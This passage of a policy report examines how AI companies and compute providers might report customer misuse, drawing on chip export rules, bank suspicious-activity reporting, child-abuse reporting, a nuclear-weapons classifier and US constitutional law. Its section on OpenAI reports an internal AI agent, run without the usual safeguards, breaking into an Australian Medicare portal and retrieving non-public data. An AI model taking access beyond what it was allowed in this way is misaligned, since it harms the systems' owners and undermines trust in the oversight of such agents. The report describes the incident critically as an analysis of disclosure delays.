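Congress has been considering two bills that would give companies clearer duties. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location verification on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department explicit power to regulate who can rent advanced chips over the internet, and on what terms, when national security is at stake. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had still not passed it in July. At the December hearing, Scott said that export-control bills from several senators belonged in the annual defence act, and Warren said she was working to pass the restrictions that had failed the year before. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Huang said Nvidia was strengthening its own safeguards.

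On 19 November, before Congress had acted, the Commerce Department brought in a rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which controls that access by requiring licences for the chips. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after buying its chips. Chip exporters and data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

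The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American and the seller reports the sale. If this requirement had been in force in 2024, a government official would have seen Megaspeed's orders before any chips were shipped. A front company might still have obtained a licence, but the government could have compared the application with what its intelligence agencies knew, and Nvidia could have relied on the government's decision.

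The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges, unusually for a press release, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Together with Bessent's criticism of Lutnick, this suggests that the department responsible for export controls was not the one pushing hardest to tighten them, and that governments as well as companies can lack the motive to act.

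The rule's details could still change. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies can comment until 19 January 2027 and calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals contestable. Data centres that already served the restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence if they want to continue. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, so an operator may have to work out whether a customer is really running one.

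The definition of "significant" matters most for national-scale misuse. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The chip in the earlier examples performs 1,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so it scores 16,000. A data centre could provide up to 750 such chips to restricted companies without a licence under this part of the rule. That is a sensible limit for stopping a Chinese developer from training a leading model abroad, but it is far above the 24 chips a police unit might want for reading people's messages.

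The remote-access restriction does not cover other governments. It depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so an interior ministry in a country under no US arms embargo could rent 24,000 chips to watch its own citizens, and the restriction would not require the data-centre operator to ask how the chips would be used.

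## Comparison with banks and online platforms that must report on their customers

Export controls prohibit chip sellers from supplying certain customers. American banks and online platforms must also tell the authorities when a customer appears to be committing certain crimes. Banks have done this for decades, so there is a long record of how companies behave when a government requires them to watch their customers.

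### What the Bank Secrecy Act requires

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as later amended, requires banks, casinos, money transfer firms and similar businesses to verify their customers' identities, keep records, and send reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains these duties. Most of these businesses must also have internal controls, staff training, independent audits and a named person in charge of compliance.

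Most of the reports are about cash. A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. A suspicious activity report takes judgement, because the bank files it when a transaction might involve money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. A string of deposits just under $10,000 is a typical reason. (This trick is called smurfing, and a customer who splits a training run among four compute providers is doing much the same thing.)

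A bank can't escape its duty to report suspicious activity by not looking for it, since regulators can fine it for lacking a proper detection system. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties that fiscal year in three cases, including one against TD Bank.

Front companies are a problem for both banks and compute providers, and the government has recently made their owners harder to identify. The Treasury had been collecting the names of companies' real owners, but in 2025 FinCEN exempted more than 99% of the companies that had to report. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that FinCEN made the exemption for US companies permanent in August. ABA Banking Journal (2026), the American Bankers Association's magazine, reports the association's complaint that banks can't bear the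 burden of identifying owners alone. A compute provider that copied banks' customer checks would also have to work without those ownership reports.

### How many of the reports investigators use

In the 2025 fiscal year, businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and 21.5 million cash reports.

Investigators never open most of the cash reports. GAO found that between 2014 and 2023 law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in that period. Some agencies also search their own copies of the data, but even including those searches, agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Adjusting it would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90%.

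GAO's access figures don't cover suspicious activity reports. The nearest evidence is how often these reports turn up in investigations, and by that measure the system looks better. In 88.6% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in 2025, the main subject already appeared in a Bank Secrecy Act report, but only 11.7% of their cases began with a report. At the FBI, 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime had a link to a bank's report, compared with 15.1% of those into international terrorism. Bank reports therefore seem to help mostly when investigators already have a name, whereas a government hoping for early warning of a hidden intelligence operation needs reports that identify people it doesn't already suspect.

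Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the law, points out that businesses now file about 78,000 reports of all kinds a day. FinCEN counts 5,957 FBI arrests tied to reports in 2025, or one for roughly every 4,800 reports filed. This ratio understates how useful the reports are, because more than 460 agencies use the data and many investigations don't lead to an arrest in the same year. It isn't clear what a fair comparison would be. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no comprehensive, government-wide data on the results of money laundering investigations. A Justice Department unit was working on a database that might have supplied this data, but the department closed the unit in 2025.

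FinCEN surveys its users, and about 90% of the roughly 1,400 people who chose to respond in 2025 found the data valuable. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

The cost to banks is also uncertain. In 2006 the economist Előd Takáts cited a FinCEN estimate that a suspicious activity report takes between half an hour and three hours to complete. At that rate, 4.8 million reports would take 2.4 to 14.4 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,300 to 8,000 people. This excludes monitoring transactions and dismissing false alarms, which probably take longer. FinCEN credits its recent deregulation with $10 billion in savings, according to *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. That figure is the agency's estimate of the benefits of its own reforms, and it doesn't give the total cost of compliance.

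### Why banks may report too much

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) formally models what happens when regulators fine banks for the laundering they miss but never for reporting honest customers. In the model, a bank monitors payments and decides which to report. The government uses the reports to decide where to investigate, but it can't see how suspicious the bank was of each payment.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments, ten of which are money laundering. If its checks are right 90% of the time, it flags nine of those ten payments, along with 99 of the 990 legitimate ones. If it reports only these 108 payments, one in 12 reports involves actual laundering, and one laundering payment is among the 892 it doesn't report.

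In the model, the government investigates a payment harder the more likely it is to be laundered. In this example, a reported payment is 74 times as likely to be laundered as an unreported one. If the government has a 1% chance of uncovering laundering in an unreported payment, it has about a 74% chance in a reported one. It would then catch 6.7 of the ten launderers on average.

Now consider a payment that looks innocent. A report costs the bank $50 in staff time. If the bank stays silent, it pays a fine, F, only if the payment is laundered after all (one chance in 892) and the government finds out (1%). It will therefore report the payment anyway if

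F × 1/892 × 1% > $50,

that is, if the fine is more than about $4.5 million. Above that level the bank reports all 1,000 payments. The government then has no idea where to look, spreads its effort evenly and catches 0.9 of the ten launderers, exactly as many as it would with no reports at all.

A very small fine doesn't work either. If checking costs the bank $9 per payment, any fine below $160,000 makes it cheaper not to check at all.

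Takáts concludes from this that the government should lower the fine when a crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates a more harmful crime harder, so the bank is more likely to be fined for a miss, and a lower fine keeps it from reporting everything. Takáts also suggests a fine-free period for banks with a good reporting record, or a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would double the cost of reporting, and so double the fine the bank could face before it began to report everything.

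American figures up to 2004 fit the theory. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But prosecutions can fall for many reasons, including a change in prosecutors' priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same.

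Better data from Italy, however, suggest that pressure from the authorities can improve banks' reporting. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks went on to report more, especially if the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive. Italian banks may not have reached that point. Inspections also differ from fines for missed cases, which punish only the result, because an inspector can look at how a bank makes its decisions.

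Some useless reports result from the reporting rules, not from large fines. Cannabis is legal in many states but illegal under federal law, so banks file suspicious activity reports on cannabis businesses. In about 80% of these, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), the bank reports no suspicion beyond the fact that the customer sells cannabis.

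US regulators have moved towards Takáts's remedy. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk customers, and in July the Federal Reserve proposed that its supervisors focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated technical ones.

An AI developer that faced large fines only for missing misuse would have the same reason to over-report. The first filter in the earlier example raised about 100,000 false alerts a day. If the developer forwarded them all, the authorities would receive more than 36 million reports a year from one company, more than they now get from all the businesses covered by the Bank Secrecy Act. If it forwarded only the alerts that passed its second filter, they would get about 370,000 a year.

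### The rule on child sexual abuse material

Online platforms work under a different rule. A US company that becomes aware of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of 15 technology firms' disclosures, explains that companies don't have to search for such material. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and to attempts to entice children online.

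NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies. More than 2,000 companies had registered to report, but only about 300 submitted any reports, and five of them supplied over 75% of the total. Meta sent nearly 11 million, according to The Washington Times (2026).

These numbers depend heavily on how hard a company looks. NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) lists 267 reports in 2023 from Apple, which has an enormous number of users, and 25,497 from Amazon's photo storage service. It is hard to believe that Apple's customers had about a hundredth as much of this material. Anthropic, then a much smaller company, made one report.

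Companies also differ in what they put in a report. NCMEC can pass a report to the right police force only if it can tell where the offence took place. The 2025 figures below are from TechNadu's *8 Tech Giants’ CSAM Reporting Deficiencies Investigated Following NCMEC Documented Findings*.

| Company | Reports | Share with usable location information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | 0% |
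| Grindr (dating app) | 111,000 | 4% |
| Invoke AI (image generation) | 2,838 | 0% |
| Streamable (video hosting) | 1,596 | 39% |
| Box (file storage) | 1,131 | 12% |
| Zoom (video calls) | 768 | 45% |

Amazon's reports came from scanning data meant for training AI models. Senator Charles Grassley, who investigated the matter, said that Amazon had deliberately designed its system not to collect information about users. A training dataset has no users in the ordinary sense, which may partly explain why the reports lacked this information, but the police still received more than a million reports that they could not act on.

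Other companies sent too many reports. TikTok reported videos of adults and of clothed children, and when NCMEC complained, the company replied that it had other priorities. Investigators closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's because they contained too little information to open a case.

### Whether a reporting duty discourages looking

If the law requires a company to report only what it finds, the company can avoid the work and embarrassment of reporting by not looking. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, de Mello Barreto (2025) warns that such a law for AI misuse could lead some companies to stop monitoring. In terms of the earlier formula, the law adds nothing to the penalty that a company avoids by monitoring (P), because a company that doesn't look breaks no rule. The law may also raise the cost of monitoring, since a company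 that looks must properly report what it finds.

End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, limits what online platforms can find and report. Meta reports abuse material that it finds on public Facebook pages, but it can't scan WhatsApp messages in the same way because WhatsApp encrypts them by default. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), noted that Google Messages, Discord and Facebook Messenger had all introduced end-to-end encryption since 2022.

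This doesn't prove that the companies wanted to avoid reporting. Encryption also protects users from hackers, abusive partners and governments, and many customers want it. Meta searched its other services and sent in 11 million reports, which it is unlikely to have done if its main aim were to have nothing to report. Dozens of companies also search for abuse material voluntarily. NCMEC gives 78 of them a list of over 12 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and videos for finding copies automatically.

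A duty to report achieves little if companies don't search for what they must report. In December 2020, a change in European Union law removed the legal basis for companies' voluntary scanning for child sexual abuse material. The American duty to report did not change, but reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, and stayed down until a temporary law allowed scanning again.

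That temporary law expired on 3 April 2026, and this time the effect was less clear. German federal police were still getting more than 10,000 tips a month in June, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister 2026), an article on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org. Some companies may have continued to scan, or many tips may come from public posts and other material that the law doesn't cover. Either way, a loss of access won't necessarily cut reports by half.

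AI companies can limit what they see of their customers' activity by offering zero data retention or confidential computing, or by releasing models that run on the customer's own device. De Mello Barreto adds homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, which some companies are trying to adapt to AI models. Each of these has legitimate uses, so a government couldn't tell from the choice alone whether a company was protecting its customers or itself. The government could instead copy the banking rule and require a reasonable monitoring system, though this would again risk producing too many reports.

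### What improved the reports

The REPORT Act changed what companies reported. In 2025, reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% and reports of online enticement by 158%. NCMEC attributes much of the rise to the new duty, which suggests that companies had not been reporting many cases they knew about or could easily have found. But in April 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to four companies whose total reports had fallen since the law passed, according to Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025). A lower total isn't always worse, because some reports are duplicates or false alarms.

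NCMEC tells companies when their reports regularly lack useful information, but this had little effect on some of them. Grindr was "generally unresponsive", and the share of its reports that gave a location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. In April 2026 Grassley published NCMEC's criticisms of eight companies and demanded answers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, NCMEC later told him that all eight had significantly improved. His pressure doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Meta and X.AI had begun to improve in 2025. But companies apparently paid more attention to feedback when a powerful senator made it public.

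Banks get much less feedback. The GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies mostly don't record how they use banks' reports, so FinCEN can't tell a bank which of its reports were useful (ABA Banking Journal, *Government watchdog*, 2022). Representatives of financial firms told the GAO they wanted more information about current threats and more advice on writing reports. FinCEN does issue alerts that can help a bank recognise a front company it would otherwise miss, including one in 2025 on Iran's oil smuggling and weapons procurement.

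The government can also tell companies which names to look for. Under a law passed after the September 2001 attacks, investigators can send banks the names of people they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and the banks search their records. In 2025 investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects, and nearly 14,000 institutions returned 64,259 matches. This system would suit compute providers well, because a provider may not recognise a front company but can easily check whether a named company is a customer, without reading anyone's files.

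The same law lets banks share suspicions with one another. About 7,200 institutions have signed up, but only around 65,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing. Compute providers would need similar legal permission to add up the usage of a customer who split a job among them, but the banks' experience suggests permission alone may not lead to much sharing.

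An AI reporting rule could also specify what a report must contain. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a guide for platforms, asks for the user's name and contact details, the internet addresses used (with dates and times), and the offending files. An AI developer could supply most of these and explain why it thought the conversation was misuse.

### How far the comparison holds

Banks and online platforms have information that is easier to interpret than what AI companies have. A payment has an amount, a sender, a recipient and a date, in a form that every bank understands. Child sexual abuse images are easier still, because possessing them is a crime whoever the owner is, and software can recognise a known image by its digital fingerprint. NCMEC's staff check each image at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the shared list.

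A compute provider's records carry no such labels. The provider could file something like the cash report for every customer above a fixed amount of compute, because that requires no judgement, but the imaginary interior ministry's 24 chips would not trigger one. As computing costs fell, more ordinary customers would also cross the threshold unless the government kept raising it, as has happened with the $10,000 limit because of inflation.

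AI developers fall somewhere between banks and online platforms. A request for help with a nerve agent is fairly close to an abuse image on a platform, since few people have a good reason to make such a request. Whether hacking or surveillance software is misuse depends largely on its purpose, so a developer would have to report a suspicion, as a bank does, but without a bank's standard records to support it.

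False reports also do more damage when they contain conversations. Takáts mentions that a bank falsely reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering. That report concerned money, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions. De Mello Barreto argues that AI conversations may therefore need stronger protection than bank records. The safeguards suggested in the commentary include scanning only for a short list of catastrophic dangers, keeping unflagged conversations from the government, deleting data after a set period, and barring the police from using the data for any other purpose.

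Those limits would leave out most surveillance and fraud. A broader duty would catch more, but it would be dangerous wherever the government itself is misusing compute. Banks report to the state, and a reporting law in the interior ministry's own country would probably require AI developers to do the same. If plans for an opposition rally counted as suspicious under that law, developers would be sending the ministry the names of the people it was looking for.

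## Legal and policy analysis: what governments can do that companies cannot, and the reverse

A company's report about a customer is useful only if the government that receives it can do something the company can't. Governments usually can, because they have the power to intercept messages, demand records, freeze bank accounts and imprison people. But they rarely see what a customer types into an AI model, which is often the best evidence of misuse.

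### What each side can do

Zelikow and colleagues argue that governments have to assess for themselves what hostile states could do with the most advanced AI. A hostile state might build a model unlike any that companies sell, so no company would have tested anything like it. Defending against it may also require data that only governments hold, including classified intelligence, police information and readings from government computer systems. Zelikow and colleagues write that companies "should not grade their own homework", and they want democratic governments to decide how much risk a product's benefits justify. Eric Schmidt, one of the four, used to run Google, so the argument doesn't come only from people who distrust technology companies.

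The point about data was made with enemy weapons in mind more than ordinary customers, but it applies to both. An intelligence agency may, for instance, have a recording of the person who set up a front company that passed a provider's checks.

David Kris, who formerly led the US Justice Department's national security division, describes in *Non-State Entities and National Security* (2026) how technology, data and talent have moved from governments to companies since the late 20th century. He says large technology companies are now routinely the first to find, stop and attribute cyberattacks. In 2024 the US director of national intelligence acknowledged that the private sector had talent and knowledge in key fields that the government couldn't access. When Google launched a unit to disrupt hackers, it cited a "unique vantage point" that government agencies sometimes lack. Google sells security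 services, so this is partly advertising, but Anthropic's view of the Yemeni missile group's unfinished software is a good example of such a vantage point.

| | Government | Compute provider or AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret intelligence | intercepted messages, informants, files from allies | almost none, unless an agency shares some |
| Legal compulsion | can demand records and order a product offline | can refuse service and enforce contracts |
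| View across companies | can require the same figures from every company in its territory | its own customers, plus tips from rivals |
| Prosecution and sanctions | can arrest people, freeze money and blacklist firms | can ban accounts and sue |
| Direct sight of use | usually only after a request or court order | text for most developers, bills and hardware readings for providers |
| Technical skill | strong in some secret fields, such as nuclear weapons | strong in AI and much of cybersecurity |
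| Speed | from days to more than a year | can block a request in seconds once it recognises a problem |

A government can use its legal powers to make up for some of its weaknesses. If it lacks information, for example, it can order a developer to hand over conversations, whereas no company can give itself the power to arrest a customer. This is a strong argument for putting governments in charge, provided that the law lets them demand the information they need and they use it well.

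Governments can also act quickly when they choose to. On 12 June 2026, within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government forced Anthropic to take the model offline, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the decision and called the flaw behind it a narrow way around the safeguards. Access returned on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" because the government and the company had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went. The Commerce Department was slower with Megaspeed, blacklisting it at least a year after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

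### The classifier for nuclear-weapons questions

The clearest case of a government passing secret knowledge to an AI company concerns nuclear weapons. An AI developer can see that a user is asking about uranium, but it may not know which details would help build a bomb, because governments keep many of those details secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons, knows which details would help, but it couldn't read the conversations of Anthropic's users, which the company had to keep private.

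The NNSA and Anthropic found a way around this. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test questions. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled these correctly, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the process. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the result on 21 August.

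In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

The absence of false positives is limited evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless questions, because only about 80 of the 300 test prompts were harmless. Every error was a missed weapons question, so the 5.2% of weapons questions that were missed account for the entire 3.8% error rate across all prompts. Weapons questions therefore made up 3.8/5.2, or about 73%, of the test. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless nuclear questions would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.964⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05).

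The classifier produced false positives when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Hierarchical summarisation, which analyses several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier also caught concerning content, but its example is content from a group of its own testers who didn't know the classifier was running. Anthropic hasn't described catching a real weapons programme this way.

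Even so, the method is valuable because the government never had to see a customer's conversation and the company never had to see the most secret material. It could work for other kinds of misuse if an agency can describe the warning signs in words. For example, an intelligence service could describe how a particular foreign military unit sets up front companies.

Nuclear weapons are an unusually easy subject for this because one agency holds most of the knowledge and few people have a good reason to ask how to build a bomb. Biology is harder because the same work can serve medicine or weapons, and Hersman notes that government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about it. Agencies' knowledge of how hostile groups try to acquire dangerous capabilities remains highly classified. Hersman and several US think tanks therefore want a permanent "fusion" centre where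 agencies and AI companies would pool what they know. Hersman warns that trust between government and industry is low, partly because the June shutdown seemed punitive and arbitrary.

Governments and AI companies would find it hard to agree on any list of warning signs for surveillance. The NNSA and Anthropic both wanted to stop outsiders from building nuclear weapons, but an agency that monitors protesters is unlikely to write a list that would flag its own activity.

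### Information sharing among AI companies

AI companies also pass information to one another. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about AI risks. Six companies took part in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

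- weaknesses in models, such as a way to get around their safeguards
- threats to models, including who might try to break into or manipulate them
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A company may use the information it receives through the forum's exchange only to improve safety and security. The forum also added legal safeguards to keep the exchange from violating antitrust law. Antitrust law is one of the obstacles to compute providers sharing information about a customer who splits a job among them.

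According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared security flaws, collections of tricks that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The forum says this has made their models safer, but it does not report how many misusers, if any, were caught as a result.

The agreement seems poorly suited to surveillance cases. The consultant in Mali neither broke into Claude nor used a dangerous new capability, so that case doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories. The forum defends the narrow scope by arguing that companies will keep taking part only if they receive information they can use. That is reasonable, and companies can still pass on other tips, as OpenAI did about the political posts in Kenya, though none has promised to.

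The agreement also has too few members to stop a determined user from moving elsewhere. It includes three of the largest cloud companies, but no Chinese developer and no chip maker. The forum plans to bring in other AI companies and is still exploring how to share information with governments. In August 2026 another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced a second channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

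No matter how many companies cooperate, they can do little more than ban a user from all their services. Only a government could then find and arrest that user, and it would first have to learn about the case.

### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

A 2026 breach of an Australian government website suggests that governments may learn of AI incidents late. OpenAI was running an AI agent internally, with no customer involved and without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

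Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents that the Australian government gave to parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. They informed the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email arrived.

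The Australian prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the incident, another 29 before it wrote to Australia, and the last nine inside the Australian government. The 54 days are partly excusable, because it takes time to find one incident among billions of runs. The 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and to whom. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long".

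OpenAI had no customer to offend or customer privacy to protect in this case, but it did risk embarrassing itself. A company might report a customer's misuse more readily than its own mistake, unless the customer were valuable, so the delay isn't direct evidence of how quickly companies would report misuse. Still, it shows that a company that has information may not pass it on quickly.

The Australian government also depended on OpenAI to understand the break-in. Its security agencies hadn't noticed it, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why. Officials weren't confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. OpenAI has since announced a framework for investigating and disclosing incidents in which its models act without permission.

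The Frontier Model Forum warns that tight reporting deadlines can produce unreliable reports because companies won't have finished their analysis. A law could avoid this by requiring a short first notice within days and a full explanation later. OpenAI's email described the vulnerability and offered a briefing, which is roughly what a first notice would need to include. Governments would also have to say whom companies should contact, so that the notice doesn't sit in a general inbox.

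### What the law requires at the end of 2026

As with child sexual abuse material, companies can be required to report incidents without being required to look for them. The four measures most relevant to AI companies impose different duties, but none clearly requires a company to search for misuse by its customers.

| Measure | Status | Duty to look for misuse by customers | Duty to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
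| US customer-identification rule | proposed in January 2024, not enacted as of March 2025 | would require identity checks on foreign customers, but no search of their work | would cover foreign customers' training runs that could help with cyberattacks |
| California's SB 53 | in effect since January 2026 | no | yes, for certain serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect in January 2027 | no | yes, for certain serious incidents |
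| Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | enforcement due from August 2026 | not expressly, but developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | yes, for serious incidents |

The proposed US rule came closest to giving cloud companies the duties of banks. Its provisions included audits, government approval of each provider's identification programme, and notices to the government about warning signs, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. But they would have had to report only the training runs they knew about, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025). They could therefore have complied without inspecting what customers were running.

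The Commerce Department's proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers had still not been enacted in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. By then, President Trump had revoked the Biden order behind the rule's requirement to report training runs. The identity checks have a firmer basis because they rest on an earlier order from Trump's first term. The Commerce Department's remote-access rule of November 2026 works through chip licences instead.

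Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* explains that California and New York make AI developers disclose what their most advanced models can do, but that neither state lets regulators stop a release or require particular safeguards. California's law concerns harm on the scale of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A government that secretly tracks its journalists would probably cause neither. The Trump administration has also urged Congress to override state AI laws, so the two laws may not last.

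The EU's AI Act is broader. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which could cover mass surveillance, so a regulator could argue that a developer can't reduce that risk without watching for it. But Just Security notes that neither the Act nor its accompanying guidance specifies how much a company must do. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and many governments would describe their surveillance that way.

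### What the US Constitution allows

Congress could pass a stricter law, but the Constitution limits how closely that law could make companies watch their customers. Lu, then a student at Stanford Law School, concludes that the government can probably require compute providers to report how much compute a customer uses, but probably can't require access to content that the customer has encrypted.

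The difference comes from the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that police don't need a warrant for the numbers a person has dialled, because the caller has voluntarily given them to the phone company, which records them for its own business. The ruling did not extend to what the caller says. Lu compares a customer's compute purchases and usage logs to the dialled numbers, and the customer's files to the conversation.

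A customer who encrypts files or pays for confidential computing has also tried to keep them private. Lu argues that courts would probably respect that effort, because recent Supreme Court rulings on mobile phones and location records have given digital data more protection. No court has settled the question for encrypted data in the cloud. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a text is like writing it in a foreign language, which has never given anyone a right to stop the police from translating it.

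A law that required companies to search for misuse could raise a Fourth Amendment problem. The amendment restricts only the government, so a company that searches its own service for its own reasons can report what it finds. If the law compels the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and require a warrant. In a 2020 case about child sexual abuse material, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, partly because the law required it to report such material but not to look for it.

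This makes it difficult to copy the rules that require banks to have a system for detecting suspicious payments. The Supreme Court has treated bank records much like dialled numbers, so banks can search them without raising the same problem, but AI conversations are closer to private letters.

A company's selfish motives can also have legal value. Courts have accepted that Facebook had an independent business purpose for searching its platform, and that Microsoft wanted to protect its reputation. An AI developer that already screens conversations to avoid scandals could make the same argument. A cloud provider that began looking at customers' training data only when a new law required it to would have a much weaker case.

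U.S. courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software flagged but no employee viewed. Some require one, while others do not if the automatic match is reliable enough. An AI developer that wanted its reports to be usable everywhere would therefore need people to read the flagged conversations before sending them. Cheap AI reviewers might not solve the capacity problem, because courts might not treat their review as equivalent to a person's.

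Terms of service may help show that customers consented to monitoring. One court decided that a customer had consented to Microsoft's scans of its storage service by agreeing to terms that allowed them. But another held that an email provider's right to look at messages didn't end users' right to privacy from the government. A developer whose terms plainly state that it monitors conversations and reports crimes is in a better position to show consent than a cloud provider that promises not to look.

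Lu also examines the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from having to express views they don't hold. The government can require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if this isn't too burdensome. The total number of computing operations would probably qualify, but a provider's opinion on whether a customer's model could help criminals might not. Lu thinks an order to build a tool for breaking customers' encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because it would force a provider to contradict its own public promises of privacy.

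This is the most contestable part of Lu's analysis because it depends on treating encryption software as a statement of the company's views. Critics reply that such software is simply a tool. A court nearly decided the question in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software for unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in first.

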